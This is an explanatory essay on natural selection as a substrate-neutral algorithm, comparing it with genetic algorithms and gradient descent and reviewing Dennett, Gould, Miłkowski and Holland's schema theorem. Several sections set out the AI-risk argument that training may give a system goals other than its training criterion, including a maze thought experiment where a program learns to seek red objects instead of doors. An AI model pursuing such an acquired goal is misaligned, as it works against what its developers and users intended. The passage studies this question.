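# Natural selection as a substrate-neutral algorithm, and what that allows us to infer about machine learning

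## How natural selection, genetic algorithms and gradient descent work

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when some heritable differences among its members affect how much they reproduce. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed it in 1858 to explain living things. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is an algorithm, by which he meant a formal process of simple, mindless steps that reliably yields a certain sort of result. Such a process is substrate-neutral, meaning that its results depend on its logical steps and not on the material that carries them out. If Dennett was right, natural selection does not require flesh or DNA and can run on a computer.

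Computer scientists have run processes close to natural selection. John Holland's genetic algorithms bred solutions to problems, and researchers in artificial life wrote small programs that copied themselves and competed. Most of today's AI systems are trained instead by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a model step by step to reduce its errors. Writers on AI risk have nonetheless compared this training with evolution and drawn conclusions about the goals that trained systems may end up with.

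### Natural selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, about wolves. Some wolves have longer legs than others. The longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more offspring, which tend to have long legs too. This completes one cycle, and the next begins with a population in which long legs are slightly more common.

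Slight advantages add up over generations. Suppose one wolf in ten has long legs, long-legged wolves leave 1.2 surviving offspring for every one that the others leave, and offspring always match their parents (real heredity is much less exact). The long-legged share rises to just under 12 per cent after one generation and about 81 per cent after twenty.

The best-known summary of what natural selection requires comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. In his 1978 wording, individuals vary, the variation is to some degree heritable, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds these three conditions at the core of most such summaries, though they do not cover every case. If two variants leave the same number of offspring but one breeds twice as fast, the population will still change. Heredity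 and reproductive advantage also have to occur in the same parents. If the long-legged wolves with the most pups are the ones whose pups do not take after them, long legs may fail to spread.

Changes due to luck do not count as natural selection. If a flood happens to drown the short-legged wolves in one valley, the population changes, but not because of the wolves' legs. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) objects to equating natural selection with "mere differential reproduction", because the difference in reproduction has to result from a difference in design. For the same reason, fitness, the biologist's word for reproductive success, usually means the *expected* number of offspring rather than the number a particular animal happens to have (*Biological Altruism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003).

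An organism can pass on its genes by helping relatives reproduce as well as by having offspring, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. Inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced, counts an organism's effects on both its own reproduction and its relatives', weighting the effects on relatives by relatedness: one half for a full sibling, one quarter for a half-sibling and one eighth for a cousin. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, stress that each offspring should count only once, so offspring that an animal has because of another's help count towards the helper's inclusive fitness and not its own. Hamilton's rule follows from this way of counting. Selection favours a helpful act when *br* > *c*, where *c* is the reproduction the helper loses, *b* is the reproduction the recipient gains and *r* is their relatedness. A gene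 that leads an animal to have one fewer offspring so that a full brother can have three more can therefore spread, because half of three is more than one.

Nothing in the cycle evaluates the wolves. In *An Alien God*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that mutation is random and selection is not, but that selection is only a correlation between genes and reproduction, with no foresight. His example is the human retina, whose nerves run across the front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass back through. An engineer would turn the retina around, but no single mutation can do that, and an animal with a half-rebuilt retina would be blind, so the arrangement persists.

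### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm is a search program that borrows this cycle. The programmer first decides how to write down a candidate solution, often as a string of ones and zeros, and supplies a fitness function, a piece of code that gives any candidate a score. The program then fills a population with random strings and repeats four steps:

1. It scores every candidate.
2. It picks parents, giving the higher scorers more chances, so that a very good candidate may enter the breeding pool several times.
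3. It recombines pairs of parents by cutting both strings at some point and swapping the ends.
4. It mutates the results by flipping an occasional digit, and the new strings become the next population.

A toy problem is to find a six-digit string with as many ones as possible. The parents 110010 and 001111 score three and four. Cutting both in the middle and swapping their second halves yields 110111, which scores five, and 001010, which scores two. The first child is likely to become a parent in the next round and the second is not. High-scoring strings accumulate even though the program has no instructions about where the ones should go.

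Genetic algorithms are of interest for problems where a person can recognise a good answer without knowing how to construct one. Holland's article *Genetic Algorithms* presented them as a way to solve problems that the programs' own creators do not fully understand. He saw natural selection as a way round one of the greatest hurdles in software design. A person still has to write the fitness function, so a string's "fitness" is whatever score the programmer decided to give it, unlike a wolf's fitness, which is how many descendants it can expect.

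### Gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, developers choose a loss function (some call it a cost function), which measures how far the network's outputs fall from the right answers, and then look for parameter values that make the loss small. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes, pictures someone looking for the lowest point of a landscape in complete darkness with only a ball to help. The person sets the ball down, lets it roll a little, stops it, and lets it roll again. The height of the ground is the loss, the ball's position is the current setting of the parameters, and the direction of the roll is the downhill slope, or negative gradient. In symbols, each step replaces a parameter θ with

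θ − ε · ∂J/∂θ,

where *J* is the loss, ∂J/∂θ is its slope as θ changes, and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The simplest case of gradient descent has one parameter and one example. The model predicts *y* as θ times *x*, the example is *x* = 2 and *y* = 6, and the loss is half the squared error. At θ = 1 the model predicts 2, which misses by 4 and gives a loss of 8. The slope there is −8, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises θ to 1.8, and the loss falls to 2.88. The next step raises θ to 2.28 and reduces the loss to about 1.04. Further steps bring θ closer to 3, where the prediction is exact. A large language model is trained the same way, but with billions of parameters, and its main training task is to predict the next word of a text.

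In practice, each step of gradient descent uses a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch, which takes less computation and adds some useful noise. Without that noise, training can settle in a local minimum, where the error is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible. Hanada's example is an image classifier that learns from photographs in which several huskies stand in snow. It may settle on the rule that snow means dog, but the local minimum for this rule disappears when a batch happens to contain none of those pictures. Natural selection and gradient descent both move by small local improvements, so either can stop at an arrangement that a designer free to start again would reject, as natural selection did with the backward retina.

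When nobody has a right answer to compare with, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output and receives a reward, a number that rates how good the output was. In the simplest version, which Hanada derives, the update for each response adjusts the model much as if that response had been the correct answer, but scales the adjustment by the reward. For chatbots, the reward often comes from a second model trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer.

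| | Natural selection | Genetic algorithm | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Heritable traits across a population | Candidate solutions across a population in computer memory | The parameter values of what is usually a single model, from one step to the next |
| Where new variants come from | Random mutation and recombination | Random mutation and recombination | A calculated slope, with some chance in the choice of examples |
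| What does the scoring | Nothing separate: survival and reproduction themselves | A fitness function that a programmer writes | A loss or reward function that developers choose |
| What carries over to the next cycle | The genes of the organisms that reproduced | Altered copies of high-scoring candidates | The adjusted parameters |

Unlike natural selection and genetic algorithms, gradient descent typically has no population, copying or death. People still take evolution as a guide to it because in all three, an outer process shapes a product by some standard without building that standard into the product.

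### The selection criterion and the acquired goal

The selection criterion is the measure the outer process scores by, such as fitness, loss or reward. The acquired goal is what the resulting organism or model pursues, if it pursues anything. Humans are the usual example of how much the two can differ.

Throughout human ancestry, genes spread when their effects raised inclusive fitness, but very few people have inclusive fitness as a goal. People want things like food, sex and company, and in past conditions those wants tended to lead to surviving children and thriving relatives. A couple who use contraception satisfy their desire for sex and each other's company while preventing the outcome that made those desires common. This doesn't depend on any misunderstanding of biology, and learning more biology would give them no reason to stop.

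Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, whose title phrase comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, argues that organisms carry out the adaptations that worked for their ancestors rather than calculating what would serve their genes today. The human taste for sugar and fat is an example. Fifty thousand years ago, it led people to scarce calories. Our taste buds have not changed since then, but the food supply has, and the same taste now leads people to plan for, buy and eat chocolate that harms their health.

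Biologists often describe organisms as looking designed to maximize inclusive fitness, which seems to contradict the last two paragraphs. Wild and West defend that description, but they call it an approximation and emphasize the words "as if". They mean that it describes how well traits fit the conditions that shaped them and makes no claim about motives. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* adds the condition that the effects of different behaviours on fitness simply add up.

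The other complication is that a person without children may still help relatives to have more. By Hamilton's rule, someone who forgoes two children would break even if their help led a full sibling to raise four more than otherwise. Some uses of contraception, such as spacing births so that each child does better, may also raise fitness. But it is implausible that most people who take the pill offset the children they forgo with extra nieces and nephews. The example therefore still holds as a claim about a broad pattern, though not about every couple.

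### The argument in four premises and a conclusion

The comparison that AI-risk writers draw can be set out like this, with the last line as its conclusion:

1. Natural selection is a mindless optimizer.
2. It produced goal-directed beings.
3. The goals of those beings differ from the criterion by which natural selection shaped them.
4. Training an AI system is also mindless optimization.
5. So trained systems may acquire goals other than the training criterion.

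Premise 1 depends on what "optimizer" means. In the loose sense, an optimizer is any process that searches a space of possibilities and tends to end in those that score high on some criterion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, which requires the system to contain an explicit representation of the objective it searches by. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it holds water in only because a designer searched for a shape that would. Natural selection contains no representation of fitness, so it fits the loose sense better than the strict one. Even the loose sense needs care, because selection can leave the average organism worse off. A plant that outgrows its neighbours takes their light and leaves more seed, but once every plant is tall, they all put resources into trunks that could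 have gone into seed. Conceptual analysis can clarify which sense the argument needs, and computer experiments can test whether the bare steps of selection still produce well-adapted results without living things.

Few people would dispute premise 2 for humans, but it is less clear how typical humans are. Hubinger and colleagues note that most organisms, such as plants, are not trying to achieve anything and only carry out responses that selection has built in. Natural selection can therefore produce goal-directed beings, but the human case alone does not show how often it does. The evidence for premise 3 comes from what people want and how they reproduce, together with the theory of inclusive fitness, which specifies what their wants are supposed to differ from.

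The mathematics bears mainly on premise 4. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives natural selection and gradient descent as special cases of one general expression for change. Frank states that the expression is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It can show that the two procedures update in formally similar ways, but not whether they tend to build similar things. Arguments against the analogy concern this second question. They rest on the facts that gradient descent calculates its direction, adjusts a model's parameters directly, and is run by people who can change the loss function partway through.

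Whether the conclusion follows depends largely on how strongly one reads "may". If it means only that an outer process can produce a goal-directed system whose goals differ from the process's criterion, the human case is enough to show this. Hubinger and colleagues claim little more than this for evolution, which they call "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". But if "may" means that the outcome is likely in AI systems, one favourable case from a different procedure is weak evidence, and the AI-risk texts that repeat the case do not strengthen it.

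Hubinger and colleagues suggest a mechanism in a thought experiment. Suppose that developers reward a program for reaching doors in a maze, and that every door in training is red. Going to doors and going to red things then earn the same reward, so the reward alone cannot determine which goal the program learns. The difference appears only when the program enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, much as the difference between wanting sex and having descendants became obvious only with reliable contraception. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out whether real systems go to the door or the red object.

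## Conceptual analysis: is natural selection an algorithm?

Darwin argued that if organisms vary, compete and pass on their traits, the better-equipped ones will tend to survive and leave similar offspring. He then spent most of *On the Origin of Species* on evidence that living things meet those conditions, but the argument itself is a piece of logic that would hold for anything that met them. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) argues that the process Darwin described is an algorithm, although Darwin did not have that term.

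The second part still matters, because sound logic can be useless when nobody knows whether its conditions hold. Dennett's example is the stock-market rule "buy low, sell high". Anyone who follows it will get rich, but investors cannot tell that a price was low until it is too late to act.

### Dennett's definition

Dennett lists three features of algorithms, the first of which is substrate neutrality. Long division works equally well in pencil, neon lights or skywriting, because its power comes from its logical structure, not the materials. He adds that the materials must allow the steps "to be followed exactly". Skywriting would fail on a windy day if the first digits blew away before the pilot could subtract from them.

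The second feature is underlying mindlessness. The procedure as a whole may be brilliant, but each step must be simple enough for "a dutiful idiot" or a simple machine to perform. A cookbook for great chefs can leave them to poach the fish in a suitable wine until almost done. An algorithmic recipe would list only steps that require no judgement: find a white wine labelled "dry", open it with a corkscrew, pour an inch into a pan, and so on.

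The third is guaranteed results. Whatever an algorithm does, it does every time, provided that nothing goes wrong in carrying it out.

A process with random steps, such as mutation, can still guarantee a result. Dennett's example is long division. To divide 326,574 by 47, a pupil first asks how many times 47 goes into 326. A guess of 7 gives 329, which is too much, so the pupil drops to 6. A guess of 5 leaves 91, which is more than 47, so the pupil goes up to 6. The pupil could roll a die for the first guess and still end with the right digit. An algorithm in Dennett's sense also doesn't have to stop. Some computer scientists reserve the word for programs that provably finish, but he notes that most programs in daily use run until someone stops them.

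Dennett thinks Darwin discovered a large class of related algorithms rather than a single one, and had no clear way to tell them apart. Bacteria that divide in two and wolves that mate both evolve by natural selection, but only the wolves mix the genes of two parents in every generation. What is true of one algorithm in the class may therefore be false of another. Dennett admits that the claim that algorithmic processes generated all life is empty on some readings and false on others, and he defends the readings in between.

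### Coin-tossers and tennis players

Dennett explains what an evolutionary algorithm can guarantee by comparing two knockout tournaments. In the first, 1,024 people pair off and toss coins. The 512 winners pair off again, then the remaining 256, and after ten rounds one person has won ten tosses in a row. Any particular entrant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this, but somebody is certain to do it. A gambler with 1,024 accomplices could safely bet on producing such a person, although he could not say beforehand who it would be.

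Dennett imagines the United States holding a coin-tossing tournament to choose its national coin-caller. The champion would have won 28 tosses in a row without any special talent. Their chance of winning the next toss would still be one half, the same as that of someone who lost in the first round.

The second tournament is tennis, where the players who reach the later rounds would probably beat the early losers again, though the best player may still lose because of a sprained ankle. Suppose one entrant beats any other 60 per cent of the time, and the other 1,023 are evenly matched. The favourite's chance of winning ten matches in a row is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 1 in 165. This is about six times anyone else's chance, but the favourite will usually not win the tournament. If the favourite wins 90 per cent of matches, the chance of winning the tournament rises to about 35 per cent.

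Small advantages matter more in natural selection than in a single tournament, because a trait usually has many carriers and selection repeats every generation. Some long-legged wolves will drown or fall ill, but such accidents tend to even out across a large population. A new mutation with only one carrier may well disappear however useful it is, just as the favourite can lose a tennis tournament.

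Each round of a tournament also has to test the same skill. Dennett imagines a tournament with rounds of tennis, chess, golf and finally billiards. The best golfers may be eliminated in the chess round, and the champion could be the second-worst billiards player in the field. Likewise, selection can produce a thick coat only if winters stay cold for long enough.

"Guaranteed results" therefore covers two different things. A knockout tournament always produces a winner, whatever it takes to win. A tournament of skill under stable conditions is, in Dennett's phrase, "guaranteed to tend" to favour players with a lasting ability, which makes them more likely to win but doesn't ensure it. Natural selection resembles the tournament of skill. The definition of an algorithm cannot settle how powerful its tendency is, such as whether it could have built a given organ in the time available. Dennett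 says that most disputes about Darwinism concern this question.

It also follows that evolution can be an algorithm without being an algorithm *for* producing human beings. Similarly, someone has to win a coin-tossing tournament, but the champion would be wrong to conclude that it had to be him. Dennett agrees with the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould that if the history of life started again, the chance of getting the same upright, hairless, five-fingered species would be infinitesimal. Natural selection has also produced goal-directed beings without being a procedure for producing them.

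### The idea before and after Dennett

The idea that selection does not depend on its material is older than Dennett's book. In 1970 Lewontin gave an earlier version of his three conditions of variation, heredity and unequal reproduction. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* (Schoenmakers, Reydon and Kirschning, 2024) notes that Lewontin considered the principle general because it presupposes no particular material or mechanism. The conditions do not refer to genes, cells or bodies, so the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks could later apply them to AI systems.

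Darwin's career supports Lewontin on this point. Darwin did not know how heredity worked, and his guesses were wrong, but he could still see that if offspring somehow resembled their parents, certain effects would follow. Later biologists worked out the role of genes and then of DNA without having to abandon natural selection.

In 1983 Richard Dawkins extended the idea to life on other planets in an essay called *Universal Darwinism*. He argued that natural selection is the only process we know of that could in principle explain complex adaptation, so we should expect it wherever complex life exists. Dawkins thinks of evolution in terms of replicators, things that make copies of themselves, such as DNA. Copying is a stricter requirement than Lewontin's. A wolf pup resembles its parents but isn't a copy of either, so wolves meet Lewontin's conditions without being replicators.

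John Maynard Smith, a biologist and former aircraft engineer, reviewed Dennett's book for the New York Review of Books in 1995. He accepted its central thesis and agreed that the principle holds for replicators of any kind. He saw no sure way to tell an evolved organism from a designed machine by examining it. If astronauts on Mars met an object with eyes and legs, he wrote, they would have to find out where it came from to know which it was, and even that might not be enough.

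Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, pairs Darwin with Alan Turing. The title comes from a Victorian critic, who complained that on Darwin's theory one can make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the critic described the theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd. Before there were electronic computers, "computers" were people who did calculations for a living, many of them with degrees in mathematics. Turing similarly realised that they did not need to know what arithmetic was, because a machine that follows simple rules about symbols can do the same sums. Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Schliesser*, calls the two ideas "a pair of sibling species".

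Turing explained how a machine can do a task without understanding it, and Darwin explained how such a machine can come to exist without a designer. Dennett's biological examples involve both ideas. A caddis fly larva builds a sieve that strains food from water, and the sieve's features make sense for much the same reasons as those of a lobster trap. A trap-maker can usually give these reasons, but neither the larva nor natural selection has any representation of them. Similarly, a cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it does not need to know this. Selection can therefore produce behaviour that serves an end in a creature that does not have that end in mind, so useful behaviour alone is weak evidence of an acquired goal.

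### The objection that everything is an algorithm

The philosopher Jerry Fodor in 1996 and J. C. Ahouse in 1998 objected that Dennett's claim is trivial. According to Miłkowski's *Is Evolution Algorithmic?* (2009), they argued that if every natural process is an algorithm by Dennett's definition, we learn nothing about evolution by calling it one.

Dennett had already conceded most of this. He asks whether waves sorting sand grains by size, or the sun baking cracks into a riverbed, are running an algorithm, and he finds no limit to what we could treat as one. He replies, "So what?" Only some processes become easier to understand when we treat them as algorithms, and he thinks we should judge the description by what it explains.

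His best example is annealing, in which a blacksmith strengthens metal by repeatedly heating and cooling it. When the metal first cools, crystals start to form in many places at once and fit together badly. Reheating it, without melting it, breaks up some of this structure, and the loose parts settle into a new arrangement. With the right schedule of heating and cooling, the arrangements tend to get stronger. This explanation doesn't rely on special "toughness atoms", and it would apply to any material whose parts can come together, partly break up and come together again. Computer scientists have borrowed the method, under the name "simulated annealing", to improve data structures.

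The objection succeeds against the bare statement that natural selection is an algorithm, but Dennett's main claim is stronger. He holds that the algorithmic level best explains the speed of the antelope and the wing of the eagle, and this could have been false. A "skyhook" would refute it. Dennett (1995), in *Evolution as Algorithm*, defines a skyhook as a mind-first force that is an exception to the rule that all design ultimately comes from mindless processes. He contrasts skyhooks with "cranes", such as sex, which speed up natural selection but are themselves products of it. If some organ could have arisen only with the help of foresight, Dennett would be wrong. Darwin accepted the same test. He told the geologist Charles Lyell that he would give "absolutely nothing" for his theory if it needed miraculous additions at any stage.

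Dennett's concession weakens the comparison with machine learning. If nearly any process can count as an algorithm, we can infer almost nothing about how alike natural selection and gradient descent are from the fact that both are algorithms. Annealing and long division are algorithms too. Annealing even improves things without a mind, as natural selection does, but it doesn't involve reproduction.

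### Simulating and computing

Miłkowski doesn't think Dennett has shown that evolution is an algorithm. He considers the claim nontrivial, because he denies that every natural process is an algorithm. He distinguishes processes that a computation can describe from processes that carry one out. A can opener has Dennett's three features, since it can run by hand or by motor, needs no intelligence, and reliably opens the can. But nobody would call it a computer, because we can explain everything it does without supposing that it processes information.

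He proposes stricter tests. Among other things, a computational description of a system should be simpler than the physical one, explain or predict something new, and follow the actual order of causes inside the system. We should also be able to write down the code, and to identify the system's boundaries and outputs without assuming that it computes.

Natural selection does not clearly pass the last test. Miłkowski points out that an evolutionary algorithm's loop depends on a fitness function, which he calls evaluate() and which a programmer has to write. Nature has no such function and no list of scores. If we replace evaluate() with an instruction to "select naturally in environment" and let the loop run until the end of the world, the resulting code only restates the theory of natural selection.

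More specific programs do better. Researchers have used the genomes of bacteria to predict whether the bacteria would survive a drug that destroys certain proteins, and engineers have used evolutionary algorithms to improve aircraft wings. Miłkowski accepts that a detailed enough version of the bacterial program could in principle pass his tests, but he regards the existing programs as simulations. He considers it an empirical question whether evolution in nature computes, and so far he sees little reason to think it does.

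Dennett's discussion of tournaments offers a partial reply to Miłkowski. Dennett imagines a tennis tournament with no written draw. Instead, someone builds a huge fan of fenced courts, each with two entrances and an exit that leads the winner to the next court. The fences and matches alone determine the tournament's winner, and no official scores the players' ability. If this counts as running the tournament, then prey, winters and wolves can run natural selection without an evaluate() function. Miłkowski could answer that the courts are only a more elaborate can opener, but by then the disagreement is mostly about the word "algorithm". He allows that natural selection could occur in many different materials even if it is not an algorithm, and this matters more for the comparison with machine learning than whether nature computes.

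His claim that evolutionary algorithms produce only descriptions of evolution, and not adapted populations, is harder to accept. It is right about a computer model of bacteria, which contains no bacteria. But a genetic algorithm need not be a model of anything. It actually copies strings in computer memory, and some strings leave more copies than others because of what they contain. The same is true of artificial-life programs that copy themselves. If a genetic algorithm improves the design of a wing, engineers can build the wing.

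Evolution does, however, differ from AI training in having no evaluate() function. A loss function is code that a person wrote and a computer runs at every step of training, whereas "inclusive fitness" is a biologist's summary of which genes tend to spread. Both are selection criteria, but an argument that assumes someone chose the criterion or can change it applies only to training.

### Contingency and inheritance

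Gould, the most prominent critic of Dennett's book, accepted more of it than his tone suggests. In *Darwinian Fundamentalism*, Gould (1997) says he does not see how anyone could deny that the bare mechanism of natural selection is algorithmic. But he denies that evolution as a whole is algorithmic, because it includes much more than natural selection. Many changes in DNA spread by chance because they make no difference to an organism's survival. Selection also does not explain why a meteor hit the Earth 65 million years ago and helped to wipe out the dinosaurs. Gould suggests that it does not explain why there are more than 500,000 species of beetle and fewer than 50 of priapulid worm either.

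Contingency limits what we can predict from natural selection, but it does not stop natural selection from being an algorithm. Gould (1997), in *Evolution*, writes that however long the algorithm runs, "you cannot grind out the contingent patterns" of the Earth's history, but Dennett never said that you could. Maynard Smith called the point that evolution would not repeat itself "true, but not new". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Review of Darwin's Dangerous Idea by Daniel C. Dennett*, saw no conflict between a mindless, algorithmic process and a large role for historical accident. Miłkowski answers that a meteor can be an input to an algorithm, and that programs give different outputs for different inputs.

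Gould is more convincing when he warns against crediting selection with everything that organisms can do. Reading and writing are very useful, but our brains reached their present size and form tens of thousands of years before anyone could read, so selection cannot have favoured those brains *for* reading. Gould calls such by-products "spandrels", after the triangular spaces left over beside an arch. They make it harder to use humans as a precedent for machine learning, because we cannot assume that selection favoured a given human ability or desire.

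Mitchell points out a related gap, which is that we cannot yet use the theory to predict under what conditions evolution will increase complexity, or how long it will take to move from one level of complexity to the next. Dennett had suggested rerunning evolution on computers to see what would recur. Mitchell, who worked in the field, shared the hope but thought the artificial-life programs of the time were far too primitive. The three conditions do not guarantee that complexity will rise, so they do not guarantee intelligence either.

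Gould also attacks substrate neutrality. He compares it to the cold-war "domino theory", which held that if one country turned communist, its neighbours would follow in sequence. Countries, unlike dominoes, can resist falling. Gould argues that natural selection likewise depends on its substrate, because it needs Mendelian inheritance, in which parents pass on discrete genes. Culture is Lamarckian, meaning that acquired characteristics can be inherited, because people can teach their children whatever they have learned. He says directed change in such a system is so fast that selection hardly matters.

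Gould is right that the kind of inheritance makes a difference. Under the "blending" inheritance that troubled Darwin's theory, each child would be an exact average of its two parents. If parents paired at random, the population's variance, a measure of how much its members differ, would halve every generation. After ten generations less than a thousandth would be left, and selection would have almost no differences to act on unless a lot of new variation kept arising. Mendelian inheritance avoids this problem because genes are passed on without blending.

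But strings in a computer can also be passed on without blending, so this ability is not specific to flesh or DNA. Gould's argument therefore gives us a reason to list the steps of natural selection more carefully, including the form of inheritance, but it leaves substrate neutrality intact for any material that can carry out those steps. Dennett's proviso limits the claim to such materials. A country that braces itself, for example, does not follow the domino's rule, so it does not count as a domino made of a different material.

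Maynard Smith had a similar worry about memes, Dawkins's term for ideas that spread by copying from mind to mind. He wrote that population genetics is possible because we know Mendel's laws, but that nobody knows the rules by which memes are passed on. He accepted that selection could work on any replicator, but doubted that we could say much about memes.

### What carries over to a new material

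Substrate neutrality allows us to transfer a conclusion from one material to another only if the conclusion follows from steps that occur in both. A conclusion that depends on any other feature of the original material needs its own evidence. Schoenmakers and colleagues describe a similar standard that critics have applied to evolutionary theories of society, under which both what we want to explain and how we explain it must be sufficiently like their counterparts in biology. Theories about the evolution of companies have difficulty meeting this standard because companies vary, and some outlast others, but they do not mate or descend from common ancestors as the members of a species do. Schoenmakers and colleagues also cite Godfrey-Smith's view that populations can be Darwinian to a greater or lesser degree, in which case a conclusion may carry over only in part.

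We can test the rule on the long-legged wolves. To calculate how fast their share would grow, we needed only the starting share, the rate of reproduction and the accuracy of inheritance. The result would be the same for two kinds of string in a computer with the same values. Wolves also get hungry, but hunger depends on having a body that needs food, so we cannot infer that the strings will want anything.

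Gradient descent is a harder case because it differs from natural selection in its steps as well as its material. It usually adjusts a single model in a direction it calculates, and nothing reproduces. Lewontin's conditions do not describe it, so substrate neutrality alone does not justify extending to it a conclusion that depends on those conditions.

At a more general level, natural selection and gradient descent both make many small changes to something, and which changes last depends on a criterion applied to the results. Two inner arrangements that have produced the same results in every situation so far will therefore do equally well by that criterion, even if they would behave differently somewhere new, as with the doors and the red things in the maze. So the possibility that an acquired goal will differ from the selection criterion carries over from evolution to training. How often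 this happens and which goals result may depend on how each procedure finds its changes, which natural selection and gradient descent do differently.

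## Holland's genetic algorithms: the theory and its tests

John Holland wanted a theory of adaptation that did not depend on what was adapting. *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975, reissued 1992) applies one mathematical framework to genetics, economics, game-playing, control engineering and the nervous system. Profit in an economy and payoff in a game correspond to fitness in biology.

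Forrest and Mitchell (2016), two computer scientists who worked with Holland, trace this aim to his early computer models of learning in the brain and to Ronald Fisher's *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, which joined genetics to Darwin's theory. They write that the later practical success of genetic algorithms was "just icing on the cake" for him. Holland thought that adaptation never finishes and that a system in stable equilibrium is essentially dead. Engineers, by contrast, usually run a genetic algorithm to find one good answer and stop when they have it.

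Others had proposed borrowing from evolution before Holland. In 1950 Turing suggested that researchers build a "child machine" and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. He expected to need many attempts, and he compared changes to the machine with mutations and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. He hoped to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it. In the 1960s Lawrence Fogel used mutation and selection to improve simple machines that predicted the next symbol in a sequence, a method he called evolutionary programming. In Berlin, Ingo Rechenberg made random changes to the shape of a hinged plate in a wind tunnel and kept those that reduced drag. His methods became known as evolution strategies. Holland put more emphasis on crossover, in which two parents swap parts, and added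 a theory of why it should help.

### One generation by hand

Suppose a farmer has 64 metres of fence and wants the largest possible rectangular field. A field that is *x* metres wide is 32 − *x* metres long, so its area is *x*(32 − *x*). The largest field is a square with sides of 16 metres and an area of 256 square metres. In a genetic algorithm, the candidates can be the whole-number widths from 0 to 31, written as five-digit binary numbers, and the fitness function is the area.

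The program starts with four random strings. It copies them in proportion to their fitness, so each string's expected number of copies is its score divided by the population's average score of 154.5. A lottery weighted by score decides which strings are copied, so the actual numbers depend partly on luck.

| String | Width (metres) | Area (square metres) | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
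| 00101 | 5 | 135 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 01100 | 12 | 240 | 1.55 | 2 |
| 11010 | 26 | 156 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 11101 | 29 | 87 | 0.56 | 0 |

The program then performs crossover. It pairs one copy of 01100 with 11010, cuts both after the third digit, and swaps the ends. The children are 01110 and 11000, with widths of 14 and 24. It pairs the other copy of 01100 with 00101 and cuts after the second digit, which gives 01101 and 00100, with widths of 13 and 4.

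The last step is mutation. If the last digit of 11000 flips, the width changes from 24 to 25 and the area falls from 192 to 175. This mutation is harmful, as most are once a population is fairly good.

The new population has areas of 252, 175, 247 and 112. The average has risen from 154.5 to 196.5 and the best score from 240 to 252, although one child is worse than both its parents. Different lottery draws or cuts could have lowered the average.

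### The schema theorem

Holland attributed the power of genetic algorithms to the patterns that strings share. A schema is a template such as 01###, where # can be 0 or 1. This one fits the eight strings that begin with 01, which represent widths from 8 to 15. Their average area is 230.5, compared with 170.5 for all 32 strings. The order of a schema is the number of digits it fixes, here two, and its defining length is the distance between the outermost fixed digits, here one.

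Every five-digit string fits 32 schemas, because each digit can stay or become a #. The string's score is therefore weak evidence about all 32 schemas at once, even though the program keeps no record of them. Holland called this implicit parallelism.

The schema theorem gives a lower bound on the number of copies of a schema to expect in the next generation:

expected copies ≥ *n* · (*f* / *F*) · (1 − *p* · *d* / (*L* − 1)) · (1 − *q*)^*k*

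The symbols have these meanings:

- *n* is the number of strings that fit the schema now.
- *f* is the average score of those strings, and *F* is the average score of the whole population.
- *p* is the crossover rate, the probability that two parents swap ends instead of passing on their strings whole.
- *d* is the schema's defining length.
- *L* is the length of the strings, so *L* − 1 is the number of places where a cut can fall.
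- *q* is the mutation rate, the probability that any one digit flips.
- *k* is the schema's order.

In strings of 11 digits, the schema ###1#1##### has order 2 and defining length 2. If 10 strings fit it and score 1.2 times the average, copying alone would raise the expected number to 12. With a crossover rate of 0.7, the probability of a cut between the two fixed digits is 0.7 × 2/10 = 0.14, which leaves 12 × 0.86 = 10.32. With a mutation rate of 0.01, both fixed digits survive with probability 0.99², or about 0.98, so the lower bound is about 10.1 copies.

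The true expectation can be higher than the formula gives, because a cut between the fixed digits does not destroy the schema if the other parent has the same digits in the same places. The formula also leaves out new copies of the schema, which crossover and mutation can create in strings that lacked it.

In this example, nearly all of the 20 per cent advantage is lost, even though the fixed digits are close together. If they were at opposite ends of the string, the bound would fall to about 3.5 copies. The bound is therefore higher for schemas that are short, fix few digits and score above average. Such schemas can spread exponentially at first, but their advantage shrinks as they spread, because the population's average *F* approaches *f*.

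Holland thought this growth was close to the best possible use of limited trials. He compared it to a gambler playing a two-armed slot machine without knowing the odds. The gambler must try both arms to learn which pays better, but each pull of the worse arm wastes money. Forrest and Mitchell explain that, on Holland's analysis, the gambler should increase pulls of the apparently better arm slightly faster than an exponential function of pulls of the other. Holland argued that selection allocates copies among schemas in nearly this way without anyone calculating the odds. Forrest and Mitchell write that the most controversial part of his work is whether the behaviour of adaptive systems really follows his principles.

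### The building-block hypothesis

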